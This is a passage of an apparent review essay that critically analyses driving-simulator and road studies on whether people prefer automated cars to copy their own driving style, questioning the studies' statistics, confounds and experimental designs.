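In the first part, about 40 people overtook cars on a two-lane motorway in a moving-base simulator (Käthner and Griesche give 43 participants in their abstract and 41 in their slides). They had to drive at 120 km/h, and the cars they overtook were doing 100 km/h. The left lane was free in situation A. In B a car was approaching in that lane at 140 km/h, and in C at 160 km/h, according to *Soll mein Auto so fahren wie ich?*, Käthner and Griesche's German version of the talk. Each person overtook 25 times in each situation.

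A program then grouped these manoeuvres into four typical styles for each situation, based on speed, sideways position and lateral acceleration, all relative to the distance from the car ahead. It also picked out a representative manoeuvre for every driver, so a single clumsy attempt was unlikely to count as someone's own style, which could happen in the studies that recorded each person only once.

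About three months later, 35 of the participants returned and rode in a Level 2 automated car, which they supervised. They judged the rides by **best-worst scaling**, in which people name only the best and worst of a few options at a time. In each round, they experienced three overtaking manoeuvres of roughly 40 seconds each. The five options, four typical styles and the participant's own, can form ten sets of three, with each option in six of them. Participants judged each option six times, so they probably went through all ten sets in every situation.

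The score of an option is

(times named best − times named worst) / times shown

If someone sees an option six times and names it best twice and worst once, the option scores (2 − 1) / 6, or about 0.17. Scores can range from −1 to 1.

#### How well people's own style did

Participants' own style had a positive average score in all three situations, but a positive score means only that an option did better than the average of the five. Each set of three produces one best and one worst, so the five scores always add up to zero. In each situation, one typical style, with higher lateral acceleration and smaller safety gaps, did significantly worse than the rest. If such a style scores −0.6, the other four average +0.15, even if nobody likes any of them much.

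People's own style also had a disadvantage. One of the four typical styles was the one the program had matched to the driver, and it probably felt much like the driver's own replay. When both appeared in the same set, only one could be named best.

Käthner and Griesche also report that most people preferred a style the same as or similar to their own. If "similar" means the typical style of the driver's own group, two of the five options count as a match, and a random choice would match 40% of the time. A narrow majority would therefore be only a little better than chance. According to their abstract, many participants liked their own style but not in every situation, and the great majority liked certain typical styles.

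#### What manual driving could predict

The most useful result for developers comes from a different comparison. For each situation, Käthner and Griesche took the typical style with the highest average score as a common default. They also built a function that predicts, from how a person drives by hand, which automated style that person will prefer. These are the average scores:

| Situation | Best common style | Style predicted from manual driving | Gain |
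|---|---|---|---|
| A. Left lane free | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| B. Car approaching at 140 km/h | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| C. Car approaching at 160 km/h | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.25 |

The researchers report the gains as increases of 17%, 74% and 110%, but percentages are misleading on a scale where an average option scores zero. In situation C, the predicted style received about one and a half more net votes out of six than the common default style. When the left lane was free, the default did nearly as well as the predicted style.

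This result bears directly on the slope, because the function could do better than the best common style on new drivers only if how people drive were related to what they want. But the improvement may be partly an artefact. With only 35 people, a function can fit coincidences in the data, and if the researchers tested it on the same people they used to build it, the gains in the table are too large.

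Even if the gains are real, they don't support copying the driver's own style. The function could predict a style quite unlike the driver's own, and it should have done so for some people, because participants who drove by hand with high lateral acceleration and short gaps preferred an automated car with lower acceleration and larger gaps. Griesche and colleagues report that every participant disliked styles combining small safety margins with high acceleration. Some participants presumably drove rather like that themselves, since the program had derived all the typical styles from the participants' own driving. A few people preferred a style opposite to their own, and Käthner and Griesche conclude that the car may need to interact with users to find out what they want.

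Harsh drivers wanting a gentler car would fit the results of Basu and colleagues, and slow older drivers enjoying a faster one would fit the same pattern. People's preferences would then vary less than their driving does, so the slope of preferred style against own style would be between 0 and 1. Errors in measuring own style also flatten this slope, although this is a smaller problem with 25 manoeuvres per situation than with Hartwich's single drive.

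The experiment was also unlikely to find that people want a car to drive more slowly than they do, because the instructions fixed their normal speed at 120 km/h. And because the participants were supervising the car, they may have liked it to pull out when they would have, since that made it easier to check.

### Naming a speed

If people can name any value they like, the choice of rides can't distort the answer. Delmas and colleagues took this approach in a French study, *Should my automated car drive as I do?* Participants read descriptions of someone travelling in a Level 3 car on various types of road, in different weather and traffic. For each situation, they stated how fast they would want their automated car to go and how fast they would drive themselves.

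On average, people wanted the car to go slightly slower than they would drive themselves. Those who trusted automated cars least wanted a lower speed than their own, while those who trusted them most wanted almost the same speed. Delmas and colleagues conclude that a personalised style would be better than a single style for everyone.

The small average gap can't justify that conclusion by itself, since it could also appear if everyone wanted the same speed. The study did collect two speeds in the same unit from every participant, which is enough to estimate the slope. The estimate would have to compare the two speeds across people within each situation, because both will be higher on a motorway than in a town.

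Even then, the slope would be for the style people believe they have, since nobody drove. People who have just stated one speed may well choose a second one close to it to be consistent. They also had to imagine the ride, including how it would feel to approach a queue at that speed with no foot on the brake.

The trust result is more helpful because it suggests that some of the extra caution people want comes from doubts about the automated car. If so, the offset could shrink as they get used to the car, making a correction that suits a new owner too cautious a year later. But Delmas and colleagues compared more and less trusting people and did not follow anyone over time. People who trust automated cars may differ in other ways that affect the speed they want.

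## Replayed steering on a country road

Most of the evidence so far concerns speed, gaps and overtaking, but Haselberger and colleagues studied steering in curves and past oncoming trucks. Their simulator at Kempten University of Applied Sciences has a complete car cabin on a moving platform, so people could feel the car turn. The five-kilometre route reproduced a real rural road and had more than 30 curves. Ten of the 42 participants stopped because of motion sickness. The other 32 were 29 years old on average, and about half of the participants had never driven a simulator.

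After 15 minutes of practice on a different track, participants steered along the route in clear weather, supposedly to learn it. The car controlled its own speed. The researchers secretly recorded the path each person steered, and later recorded a second drive in the rain. Each participant had eight automated rides: a passive car, a lane-centred car, a sporty car and a replay of their own steering, each in clear weather and in rain. On every ride they met four oncoming trucks at the same places, two in left-hand curves and two on straights. They rated how relaxed they felt at fixed points along the route, and answered questions about comfort and trust after each ride.

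### Three cars built from percentiles

The settings of the three designed cars came from *Self-Perception Versus Objective Driving Behavior*, an earlier study in which some of the same researchers recorded 62 German drivers in a real car. For each setting, the passive car used the 15th percentile of those drivers and the sporty car used the 85th. The lane-centred car used the mean for its acceleration limits only, and the researchers set its curve cutting and its reaction to trucks to zero.

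In curves, the cars chose their position in the lane with a linear rule:

distance from lane centre = gradient × lateral acceleration + constant

Positive values are to the left of the centre. The gradient describes how much a driver cuts curves. The passive car has a gradient of 0.042 and a constant of −0.09 m, while the sporty car has a gradient of 0.141 and a constant of +0.135 m. In a left-hand curve with a lateral acceleration of 3 m/s², the sporty car's target position is therefore 0.141 × 3 + 0.135 ≈ 0.56 m left of the centre, and the passive car's is about 0.04 m left.

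When a truck approaches, a second rule applies. Over the last 80 metres the passive car gradually moves its target to the right, until it is 22 cm right of the lane centre as the two vehicles pass. If the curve rule already puts the car further right than that, it stays there. These are the target positions that follow from the published settings:

| | Passive | Lane-centred | Sporty |
|---|---|---|---|
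| Left curve at 3 m/s² | 4 cm left | Centre | 56 cm left |
| Straight road, no truck | 9 cm right | Centre | 13.5 cm left |
| Straight road, beside a truck | 22 cm right | Centre | 1 cm right |
| Highest lateral acceleration | 3.9 m/s² | 4.7 m/s² | 5.7 m/s² |

Haselberger and colleagues say the passive car reacts most strongly to oncoming traffic. On a straight road, though, the sporty car's target moves about as far (14.5 cm, against 13 cm for the passive car). The cars differ more in how close they pass to the truck, with the passive car leaving about 20 cm more room. Only 15% of participants said they clearly noticed differences in how the cars reacted to traffic, so participants may have responded to the extra room without noticing the manoeuvre.

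The passive car is also gentler than "15th percentile" suggests. A real driver who is cautious in curves may accelerate hard or pay little attention to trucks, while the passive car is cautious in every habit. If three of these habits were unrelated, only about 0.3% of drivers (0.15³) would be at or beyond the 15th percentile on all three. The habits are probably related, so the true share is higher, but a driver like this would still be rather unusual.

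The cars also drove at different speeds. The researchers gave all three the same target speed, but each car had to slow down in curves to stay within its own acceleration limits. In a curve with a radius of 100 metres, the limits in the table allow about 71 km/h for the passive car, 78 km/h for the lane-centred car and 86 km/h for the sporty one. A preference for the passive car could therefore be partly due to its slower cornering.

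### Gentle steering was more popular than people's own

The researchers averaged the ratings over both kinds of weather. Trust is out of 5 and the other ratings are out of 10, with higher numbers always better:

| | Passive | Lane-centred | Own replay | Sporty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ride comfort | 8.40 | 7.92 | 7.06 | 5.80 |
| Freedom from stress | 8.62 | 7.79 | 7.05 | 5.60 |
| Satisfaction | 8.34 | 7.94 | 6.96 | 5.73 |
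| Predictability | 8.44 | 7.87 | 7.63 | 6.64 |
| Natural control of the car | 8.44 | 8.01 | 7.98 | 6.84 |
| Trust in the system | 3.95 | 3.89 | 3.55 | 3.04 |

The passive car did significantly better than the replay of people's own steering in every row except natural control. The replay did significantly better than the sporty car in every row. Its disadvantage against the lane-centred car is less certain, because the researchers report a significant difference for reliability (4.16 against 3.74 out of 5) but not for comfort, stress or overall trust. Participants also thought the developers took their well-being less seriously when the car replayed their own steering than when it was passive or lane-centred.

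The trucks account for part of the replay's poor result. On stretches without oncoming traffic, the average relaxation rating was 1.34 in the passive car and 0.95 in the replay, a gap of 0.39. Near a truck the gap grew to 0.65, because people became less relaxed in the replay and hardly changed in the passive car. About 60% of the gap near trucks was therefore also present without oncoming traffic.

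These averages don't show how many people liked their own steering best. Haselberger and colleagues write that some participants did, as is usually assumed, but that most preferred the passive car. They don't give numbers for each group. Comfort ratings varied much more for the replay (standard deviation 2.46) than for the passive car (1.41), as one would expect when everybody rides in the same passive car but each replay is different.

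#### Self-described drivers and their ratings

Before the rides, participants filled in the Multidimensional Driving Style Inventory, a questionnaire about their own driving. People who described themselves as angrier drivers rated comfort lower (r = −.22), and those who described themselves as more anxious trusted the system less (r = −.24). Self-described careful drivers found it more reliable (r = .24). These correlations are small. A correlation of .22 among 32 people could not reach the reported p < .001, so the researchers evidently treated all 256 rides as independent, as Basu and colleagues did with their ratings.

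The correlations also don't show who wants which style, because they combine all four cars. Angrier drivers were less comfortable in automated cars generally, but testing whether they minded the sporty car less than other people did would require a separate correlation for each car. The earlier road study also calls for caution, because self-descriptions there correlated only modestly with measured driving, mostly with acceleration and jerk.

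#### Recognising one's own steering

After each ride, participants chose one of four labels to describe it: "passive", "like on rails", "similar to mine" or "sportive". They called their own replay "similar to mine" 48.4% of the time, roughly twice what guessing would give. In a final survey, 18% said they had clearly recognised their replay, 59% saw some overlap and 23% saw none.

Haselberger and colleagues see support here for Basu's idea that people prefer the style they believe is their own, but they don't report whether participants rated the rides they labelled "similar to mine" higher, or how often they gave that label to the wrong car. Participants can't have given it to the sporty car often, since they identified that car correctly about 80% of the time, but they could have given it to the passive car as often as to the replay itself.

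### Style or clumsy steering?

A replay reproduces a person's driving style along with every late correction and every wobble caused by unfamiliar simulator steering, whereas a computer steers the designed cars smoothly. People who rated the replay below the passive car may have disliked these errors rather than the driving style. Basu and colleagues smoothed some of their recordings, but Haselberger and colleagues describe no smoothing. They mention that simulator driving can be unstable and list the unfamiliar environment as a limitation, but don't discuss how this could have affected the replay's ratings.

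Small steering errors can matter more to a passenger than large differences in driving style. Suppose a driver weaves 5 cm to either side of the intended line, once every two seconds. For a regular weave, the peak sideways acceleration is (2π × frequency)² × amplitude, which here is (2π × 0.5)² × 0.05 ≈ 0.5 m/s². A smooth movement of 30 cm to either side over ten seconds produces (2π × 0.1)² × 0.3 ≈ 0.12 m/s². The weave is a sixth as wide but produces about four times the acceleration. The passenger also feels these corrections without warning, while the driver expects them because they are making them.

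The results give mixed evidence about how much noise there was. Comfort in the replay rose slightly from clear weather (6.94) to rain (7.18), although it fell in both the passive and the sporty car. The researchers suggest that people steered more carefully in the rain. But participants also did the rainy drive later, after more practice, so they may simply have made fewer errors. The rise in comfort was not significant, and predictability fell from 7.84 to 7.40, which doesn't fit either explanation well.

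Participants rated the replay's control of the car about as natural as the lane-centred car's. Severe jitter should have lowered this rating, though some people may find a little human wobble natural. The replay's comfort rating can also be explained without jitter. If comfort falls steadily from the passive to the sporty car, a perfectly smooth car halfway between them would get (8.40 + 5.80) / 2 = 7.10, and the replay got 7.06. Participants could therefore have produced this result with smooth steering that was, on average, midway between the two cars.

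#### Jerky replays that people liked

A study at the University of Leeds is the best evidence that noise doesn't always ruin a replay. In *Effect of environmental factors and individual differences on subjective evaluation*, Hajiseyedjavadi, Boer and colleagues (2022) had 24 people drive a simulated road, controlling speed and steering, and then ride through a replay of their own drive without being told it was theirs. They also rode in three other cars, including a slow and a fast model based on 35 earlier drivers. At each beep they pressed one button if the car's behaviour was safe, natural or comfortable, and another if it wasn't.

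The replay had the most lateral jerk, with a root mean square (a kind of average that gives large values more weight) of 0.64 m/s³, compared with 0.41 for the fast model and 0.29 for the slow one. It still received the most positive responses, averaging 0.70 presses per situation. The fast model averaged 0.56, which was significantly lower. The slow model averaged about 0.11 less than the replay, a difference that could be due to chance.

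People can evidently like a replay that is rougher than the alternatives. But the models represented groups of drivers, so we can't tell whether participants liked their own style enough to put up with the roughness or disliked something about the models. The models received more negative responses in urban sections, where they had to steer around parked cars, and Hajiseyedjavadi and colleagues suggest that human drivers did this more acceptably. Participants also had a single button for "safe", "natural" and "comfortable", so we can't know which one they meant.

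#### A fairer comparison

To separate style from noise, researchers would need a noise-free model of the same driver, which the Kempten controller could provide. They could fit its gradient, constant and truck reaction to each participant's recorded drive, then let the controller steer with those values. Fitting one line through more than 30 curves would average out most of the random corrections but keep the person's habit of cutting curves. Several recorded drives would be better, because the random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of drives.

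Participants could then try four rides at the same speeds: their own style with and without their recorded steering errors, and the passive style with and without the same errors. If people like their own style as much as the passive one when both are smooth, the steering errors explain the replay's low ratings. If they still prefer the passive style, they want the car to drive differently from how they do. A smoothed version of another participant's driving would be a useful control, as it would have been in Sun's study.

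The model would have to predict the person's next drive reasonably well, or it might remove style along with the errors. Some people also steer abruptly out of habit, so part of the roughness in their steering is style. Until someone runs such an experiment, researchers can do a simpler check with the data Haselberger and colleagues have published, which include simulator measurements. They can see whether the people with the steadiest replays also gave those replays the highest ratings.

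### Natural and comfortable are different ratings

In a second Leeds experiment, drivers rated separately how comfortable and how natural a ride felt. *Drivers’ Evaluation of Different Automated Driving Styles* (Peng, Merat and colleagues, 2022) defined comfortable driving as causing no uneasiness or discomfort, and natural driving as "closest to your own driving". A naturalness rating therefore reflects how closely the car's driving resembles the way drivers believe they drive.

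The 24 participants rode along about five miles of UK road in a moving simulator. One car replayed a drive by a defensive driver and another a drive by an aggressive driver, both strangers to the participants. A neural network trained on ten other people's driving controlled the third car. Participants rated each car from −5 to +5 in 24 sections of the route, for comfort on one day and for naturalness on another.

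The researchers report the results as odds ratios. An odds ratio of 4 for comfort means that the odds of a rating above any given point on the scale were four times as high for one car as for the other.

| | Comfort | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive over aggressive | 4.0 | 1.9 |
| Defensive over learned model | 7.2 | 5.0 |
| Aggressive over learned model | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| Defensive over aggressive, high sensation seekers only | 4.5 | 1.5 (not significant) |
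| Defensive over aggressive, low sensation seekers only | 3.9 | 2.6 |

Passengers rated the defensive car the most comfortable and the most natural. The aggressive car scored much further below it on comfort than on naturalness. After the whole ride, passengers rated the aggressive car significantly more natural than the learned model, but not significantly more comfortable.

The gap is clearest among the 11 participants who scored high on a questionnaire about sensation seeking, the appetite for risk and intense experiences. They rated the aggressive and defensive cars about equally close to their own driving, but found the defensive car much more comfortable. Based on the published standard errors, the difference between their comfort and naturalness results is unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ .01, treating the two sets of ratings as independent). People may therefore not enjoy riding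 in a car even if they recognise its driving as similar to their own.

Peng and colleagues also conclude that personality influences which car feels natural. This is less certain, because the difference between high sensation seekers (1.5) and low sensation seekers (2.6) could easily be chance (p ≈ .26). The two groups barely differed on comfort. If sensation seekers do drive faster, this suggests that faster and slower drivers share a taste for defensive rides, but sensation seeking is only a rough substitute for recorded driving. In the small group the researchers used to choose the two human drivers, its correlation with driving style was .43 and not significant.

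The Leeds comparison between human and machine driving was biased towards the recorded human drives, the opposite of the problem in Kempten. The researchers chose two representative drives from eight people who each drove the route three times, and checked them for unusual manoeuvres. The learned model planned only one second ahead, which is 27 metres at 60 mph, and it changed speed often. It also stayed near the middle of the lane, but people in Kempten rated a lane-centred car fairly highly, so participants in Leeds probably disliked the model's uneven speed more than its lane position.

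#### Which similarities mattered

Participants in this experiment also drove the route themselves. In *User comfort and naturalness of automated driving*, Peng, Wei and colleagues later used these drives to calculate how much each automated ride differed from each person's own driving. For each measure, they squared the differences at matching points along the road, added them up and took the square root.

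Participants rated rides as more comfortable and more natural when the speed was closer to their own. But they preferred rides whose lateral jerk differed from their own, which would make sense if their own recordings contained steering errors they didn't want to feel as passengers. However, the calculation doesn't distinguish rides that were smoother than the participant's own from those that were rougher, and all the similarity measures together explained only 4% of the variation in comfort.

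Similarity in lane position had no significant effect on either rating, although the abstract lists it among the similarities that helped. This may partly explain why replays did well in the earlier Leeds study, where they included each person's chosen speed, and poorly in Kempten, where they reproduced only the steering.

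## Asking drivers on a German motorway to show the style they want

Basu and colleagues suspected that people might be unable to demonstrate how they want to be driven, but did not ask anyone to try. Vasile and colleagues asked people to drive on a real motorway the way an automated car should drive, and compared this with their normal driving. Kuderer and colleagues had already collected such demonstrations in 2015 to train a system, but they left showing participants the result to future work, so nobody found out whether people liked the style they had demonstrated.

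### Two drives and a ride

The 42 participants were Mercedes-Benz employees who didn't work on driver assistance. Another 17 took part, but the researchers excluded them because of long traffic jams or faulty equipment. Each person drove an S-Class by hand along a 71 km motorway route near Stuttgart, out to a car park and back. On the way out, the researchers asked them only to get to know the route and didn't mention the measuring equipment in the boot. The researchers used this half of the drive as the record of each person's own style. At the car park, they asked each person to demonstrate on the way back how they would want a Level 3 car to drive.

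Participants then rode the whole route in the passenger seat of another S-Class. The researchers presented it as a Level 3 car, with special markings and two activation buttons on the steering wheel, but it ran ordinary Level 2 assistance. A safety driver supervised the system, triggered the lane changes and took over when the system reached its limits. The system drove without intervention 76% of the time. Participants could see the safety driver, but the researchers asked them to ignore this person and imagine themselves in the driver's seat.

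The car obeyed every speed limit and never went faster than 130 km/h. The researchers varied its time headway to the car ahead between one and two seconds. Participants rated comfort and safety aloud, from −3 to +3, after every lane change, in certain curves, and whenever else they wanted to comment. They rated 2,544 situations in total, or about 61 each.

### A style score from 0 to 1

Vasile and colleagues summarised each drive in a single score, the average of four measures. They also invented two reference drivers, one very defensive and one very aggressive, to mark out the scale:

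| Measure | Very defensive driver | Very aggressive driver | Automated car's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top speed where there is no limit | 115 km/h | 180 km/h | At most 130 km/h |
| Median time headway | 2.5 s | 1.0 s | Settings from 1 to 2 s |
| Share of time with a headway below 1 s | 5% | 40% | No separate rule |
| Share of time above the speed limit | 0% | 80% | 0% |

The researchers apparently rescaled each measure so that the most defensive value in the data became 0 and the most aggressive became 1. If the reference drivers mark the two ends, a driver with a top speed of 150 km/h scores (150 − 115) / 65 = 0.54 for speed. A median headway of 1.6 s scores 0.60, spending 12% of the time below one second scores 0.20, and spending 20% of the time above the limit scores 0.25. The average is about 0.40, just low enough to count as defensive. The real scale is slightly wider because some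 participants were more extreme than the reference drivers on some measures, so the very aggressive reference driver scores 0.87 rather than 1 and the very defensive one 0.02 rather than 0.

The researchers ignored any headway longer than the distance needed to stop, because traffic had probably produced it by chance. By their formula, that distance is 107 metres at 100 km/h.

This score is easier to interpret than the one Basu and colleagues used because it can be converted roughly back into ordinary units. It also helps show what was defensive about the automated car, which scored 0.18 on average. A top speed of 130 km/h scores 0.23, and a median headway of 1.5 s scores 0.67. If the car never broke the limit and rarely followed at less than a second, the other two measures score almost nothing, and the average is about 0.2. The car was therefore defensive mainly in its speed and in avoiding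 very short gaps. Its usual following distance was closer to the aggressive end of the scale than to the defensive end, so people who liked this car did not necessarily want long gaps.

### Demonstrations that resembled normal driving

Participants scored 0.38 on average when they drove normally and 0.36 when they demonstrated the style they wanted (p = .272). If all four measures contributed equally, the difference would be about 1 km/h of top speed and 0.03 s of headway.

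The sample was large enough to detect a substantial shift. The reported test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval for the shift from about 0.02 more aggressive to 0.06 more defensive. Rounding in the published averages could extend the defensive end to about 0.08. To demonstrate a style like the automated car's, participants would have had to lower their score by 0.20 on average.

Comparing the two drives has a weakness, though, because everyone drove normally on the way out and gave their demonstration on the way back, on the opposite carriageway. If the way back had lighter traffic or fewer speed limits, that would have raised people's scores and hidden some of the extra caution they were trying to show. They may also have driven faster once they were used to the car. Having half the participants give their demonstration first would have dealt with both problems. Otherwise, the researchers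 could compare the automated car's scores in the two directions, because it followed the same rules in both, but they report only its score for the whole route.

The average could also have stayed the same because individual changes cancelled out. Based on the published figures, the change from one drive to the other had a standard deviation of about 0.12, though rounding means it could be anywhere from 0.06 to 0.18. Traffic must account for part of this. The automated car's score for the whole route had a standard deviation of 0.03, which would correspond to about 0.06 for the difference between two halves. Human drivers probably vary more with traffic than a car that never exceeds 130 km/h, so it isn't clear how much of the variation traffic explains. But some people may well have demonstrated a more cautious style and others a livelier one.

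After the drive, the researchers asked participants whether the two styles were the same and, if not, how they differed, but didn't report the answers. Participants also rated their normal driving on a scale from 1 (calm) to 5 (sporty). On average, they rated it 2.62 and guessed that a passenger would rate it 2.90 (p = .009). Both ratings agreed fairly well with the recorded style (τ = .49 and .45), so these participants had a reasonable idea of how their driving compared with other people's.

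### Comfort in a cautious car

Vasile and colleagues tested whether people were more comfortable in a car that drove like them. They counted a participant's style as similar to the car's if the two scores differed by no more than 0.16. This was true of 23 participants, and the other 19 normally drove more aggressively than the car.

The 23 drivers in the similar group rated comfort at 2.26 on average, and the other 19 rated it at 1.83 (p < .001). This difference is small. A random rating from the similar group would be higher than one from the other group about 56% of the time, counting ties as half. The p-value is also too low because the researchers treated all the ratings as independent, as Basu and colleagues did. With about 61 ratings per person, the difference would no longer be significant if ratings from the same person correlated at more than roughly .2.

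Perceived safety had no relation to the difference in style (τ = .00). That may be because safety ratings varied little, with participants giving the top rating in 68% of situations. Vasile and colleagues acknowledge that the presence of a safety driver may also have reassured participants.

Trust in automated systems rose slightly after the ride, from 3.47 to 3.64 out of 5. It rose somewhat more among people whose style was similar to the car's, but the difference between the groups could easily be due to chance (p = .165). The researchers had expected the more aggressive drivers to gain more trust, but found no sign of this. They point out that the questionnaire was about automated systems in general, which could be why one ride had so little effect.

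Vasile and colleagues interpret the comfort result as a preference for one's own style over a more defensive one, but the participants never rode in a car that copied their own driving. They all rode in a cautious car, so the people who drove most like it were the cautious drivers. Cautious drivers might be more comfortable in any automated car, or less critical when they rate one.

An aggressive car would have helped to separate these explanations. If similarity matters, aggressive drivers should be more comfortable in it than in the cautious car, and cautious drivers should be less comfortable. If cautious drivers are easier to please, they should give higher ratings in both cars. Ma and Zhang did use two cars, but their aggressive drivers' slight preference for the aggressive one could have been chance. On the motorway, everyone rode in a car that was at most slightly more aggressive than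 their own driving, so we can't tell how cautious drivers would have reacted to a much more aggressive car.

Later work has also overstated the result. *Optimization and Personalization of Assisted Driving Functions based on Implicit Driver Feedback* (Schwager, 2026) lists the study among those that found a preference for a style close to one's own, and reports that aggressive drivers gave low comfort ratings. But the more aggressive group was quite comfortable, with an average rating of 1.83 on a scale from −3 to +3, and only 3 of the 19 were aggressive or very aggressive by the original study's categories.

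Even if aggressive drivers would be more comfortable in a car that drives the way they do, a manufacturer couldn't always give them one. Two of the four measures describe speed, and one of them is the share of time above the limit. Vasile and colleagues ask how a Level 3 car could suit an aggressive driver and still obey the law, but they don't have an answer.

### Choosing a style they hadn't demonstrated

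At the end, participants chose the style they would want in a Level 3 car. The options were their normal style, the style they had demonstrated, the style of the car they had just ridden in, and something else. Of the 42 participants, 26 chose the car's style, alone or with other options. This is puzzling because the same people, when free to demonstrate any style they liked, had driven much as usual, with an average score twice the car's.

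Part of the explanation is probably that people could choose as many options as they liked, so someone who slightly preferred their own style but also found the car pleasant could choose both. The 26 would therefore accept the car's style, but we don't know how many of them liked it best. Vasile and colleagues don't report how many chose it alone, or how often people chose the other styles. A person may have one favourite style and still be happy with a fairly wide range. If so, a demonstration shows one style within that range, and accepting a ride shows that the car's style is also within it.

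Twenty-three participants already drove much like the car, so it is not surprising if they chose its style. The puzzle is why any of the more aggressive drivers chose it, and the researchers don't report how many did. Since 26 people chose the car's style, at least three must have come from the more aggressive group. If both groups chose it equally often, the number would be about twelve.

Some of the drivers may have discovered what they wanted only by riding. They had experienced the car's style as passengers, but knew their own normal and demonstrated styles only from the driver's seat. Schwager reports that Lefèvre, Carvalho and Borrelli found something similar when they first tried their personalised cruise control in a real car. They had trained it on people's manual driving, and drivers with an aggressive style would often have preferred something more defensive. If people learn what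 they want from the ride, it is too early to ask them to demonstrate it beforehand.

The more pessimistic reading is that people know what they want but can't demonstrate it. This is hard to believe for speed, because anyone who wants a car to stay at 120 km/h can drive that fast themselves, although they may drift back to their usual speed if they stop paying attention. It is more plausible for braking and following distance, which drivers control largely by habit and feel. Braking that seems gentle to the driver, who expects it, may also feel abrupt to a passenger.

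Participants expected a passenger to call their driving sportier than they did themselves, and Vasile and colleagues infer that the same ride feels more dynamic to someone who isn't driving. If so, an automated car would have to drive more cautiously than its owner to feel the same. But participants were guessing at another person's opinion, and they may have expected passengers to be harsher judges.

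Traffic could have made it harder to demonstrate a cautious style, because other cars tend to move into a long gap. It is a less convincing explanation for speed, because traffic often forces people to slow down but seldom forces them to reach 150 km/h or break a limit. Someone who wanted to demonstrate slow driving within the limit could usually have done so, and even if they changed nothing but their speeding, their score would have dropped noticeably. A driver who normally spent 40% of the time above the limit, and then obeyed it on the way back, would have lowered their score by about 0.12.

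### What the score left out

The four measures cover only speed and following distance. A driver who kept their usual speed and gaps but braked earlier, accelerated more gently and changed lanes less often would have shown a more defensive style without changing their score.

The ratings suggest that these other aspects mattered to people. Vasile and colleagues sorted participants' comments into categories and compared the people who chose the car's style with those who didn't. These are some of the average ratings that differed significantly:

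| Situation | Rating | Chose the car's style | Didn't choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of lane | Comfort | 0.21 | −1.21 |
| How hard it braked for a slower car | Comfort | 2.26 | 0.79 |
| Slowing for curves | Comfort | 1.88 | 0.75 |
| Reaction to speed limit signs | Comfort | 2.36 | 1.36 |
| Overtaking on the right | Safety | 2.60 | 0.45 |

The researchers compared 43 categories, most likely for both comfort and safety, so about four differences could have reached p < .05 by chance. They found ten such differences, in seven categories, so some are probably real.

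People may thus have turned down the car for reasons unrelated to whether it was more cautious than they were. Some wanted it to move left and go faster, while others wanted it to move back to the right, as German rules require. Most participants didn't know when German law allows overtaking on the right, so they may have thought a legal manoeuvre was dangerous. A developer could address such complaints by changing how the car chooses lanes or by explaining its manoeuvres, without making its general style more aggressive.

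In a companion paper, *Comfort and Safety in Conditional Automated Driving in Dependence on Personal Driving*, Vasile, Dinkha and colleagues (2023) examine some of what the overall score misses. They studied how 42 participants, very probably the same ones, followed other cars and braked for slower ones. They compared the automated car's behaviour in these situations with each person's normal and demonstrated behaviour, and related the differences to the ratings. They conclude that participants could demonstrate the behaviour they found comfortable, and that people prefer a car that behaves much as they do or more defensively.

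This is evidence that people can demonstrate what they want, at least for these two manoeuvres. It also makes the small change in the overall score less surprising, since a person could brake differently without driving more slowly overall. But the two papers very probably rely on the same rides in one cautious car, so they aren't independent evidence. Also, no one rode in a car that reproduced their demonstration.

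### Would people like the ride they demonstrated?

A manufacturer could easily ask owners for demonstrations. Schwager describes a personalised cruise control by Bifulco, Simonelli and Di Pace with a learning mode. The driver switches it on and demonstrates a preferred style, which the system then imitates. The driver can repeat this whenever traffic conditions or preferences change. This has an advantage over recording everyday driving, because owners know they are teaching the car and can leave out habits they don't want it to copy.

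A demonstration only helps if it differs from everyday driving in a way that the person later appreciates. If people drive as usual in learning mode, the manufacturer could use the recordings it already has. If they drive differently mostly because of traffic or inattention, the car will learn variations that have little to do with their preferences. Schwager notes that several researchers see inconsistent human driving as a limit on this kind of personalisation, so a single demonstration may not be enough.

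Researchers could test the method by letting people ride in three cars without telling them which is which. One would replay their normal drive, another their demonstration, and the third a more cautious version of the demonstration. If people preferred the demonstration to their normal drive, asking for it would be worthwhile. If they preferred the more cautious version to both, the demonstration would have been less cautious than they wanted. After the rides, the researchers could ask for a second demonstration. People who now drove more cautiously would probably have learned what they wanted by being passengers. People who preferred the cautious ride but still drove as usual would be the best evidence that some drivers can't demonstrate the style they want.

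## Letting people set the car's style themselves

Someone who can't demonstrate the driving style they want may still recognise it during a ride, so a car can let people adjust its settings until they are satisfied. This form of preference elicitation gives people more styles to choose from than a handful of recorded drives.

*Empirical Validation of Human-Centered Driving Style Parameterization in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Shah, Weber and Luedtke, 2026) compared such settings with manual driving. At the German Aerospace Center, 14 people drove along a motorway in a simulator with a VW Golf cabin on a moving platform. The researchers asked them to drive as they normally would while obeying the traffic rules. They then rode in an automated car and changed its style on a screen in the centre console. Changes took effect immediately, and the researchers encouraged them to try different settings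 until the ride felt comfortable and acceptable.

For each person and condition, the researchers calculated mean speed, jerk, distance from the lane centre and time headway. The automated drives were slower, smoother and more centred than the manual ones, with longer headways. Shah and colleagues conclude that people don't want a copy of their own driving, and that their preferences were often "inversely related" to it. Taken literally, this would mean that faster drivers want slower cars, so a developer could record how someone drives and set the car to do the opposite.

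### Does a fast driver want a slow car?

The claim rests on cosine similarity, which measures whether two lists of numbers point in the same direction. To calculate it, one multiplies the matching entries, adds up the products and divides by the lengths of the two lists:

cosine = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (√(a₁² + a₂² + …) × √(b₁² + b₂² + …))

The result is 1 if the lists point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The researchers first standardised each measure, so a positive entry is above average and a negative one is below, and the result depends heavily on which average they used.

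Take two invented drivers. Both want the automated car to go 20 km/h slower than they drive and to leave 0.6 s more headway:

| | Driver A | Driver B |
|---|---|---|
| Manual speed | 130 km/h | 126 km/h |
| Automated speed | 110 km/h | 106 km/h |
| Manual headway | 1.2 s | 1.4 s |
| Automated headway | 1.8 s | 2.0 s |
| **Cosine, standardised over both conditions together** | **−0.99** | **−0.99** |
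| **Cosine, standardised within each condition** | **1** | **1** |

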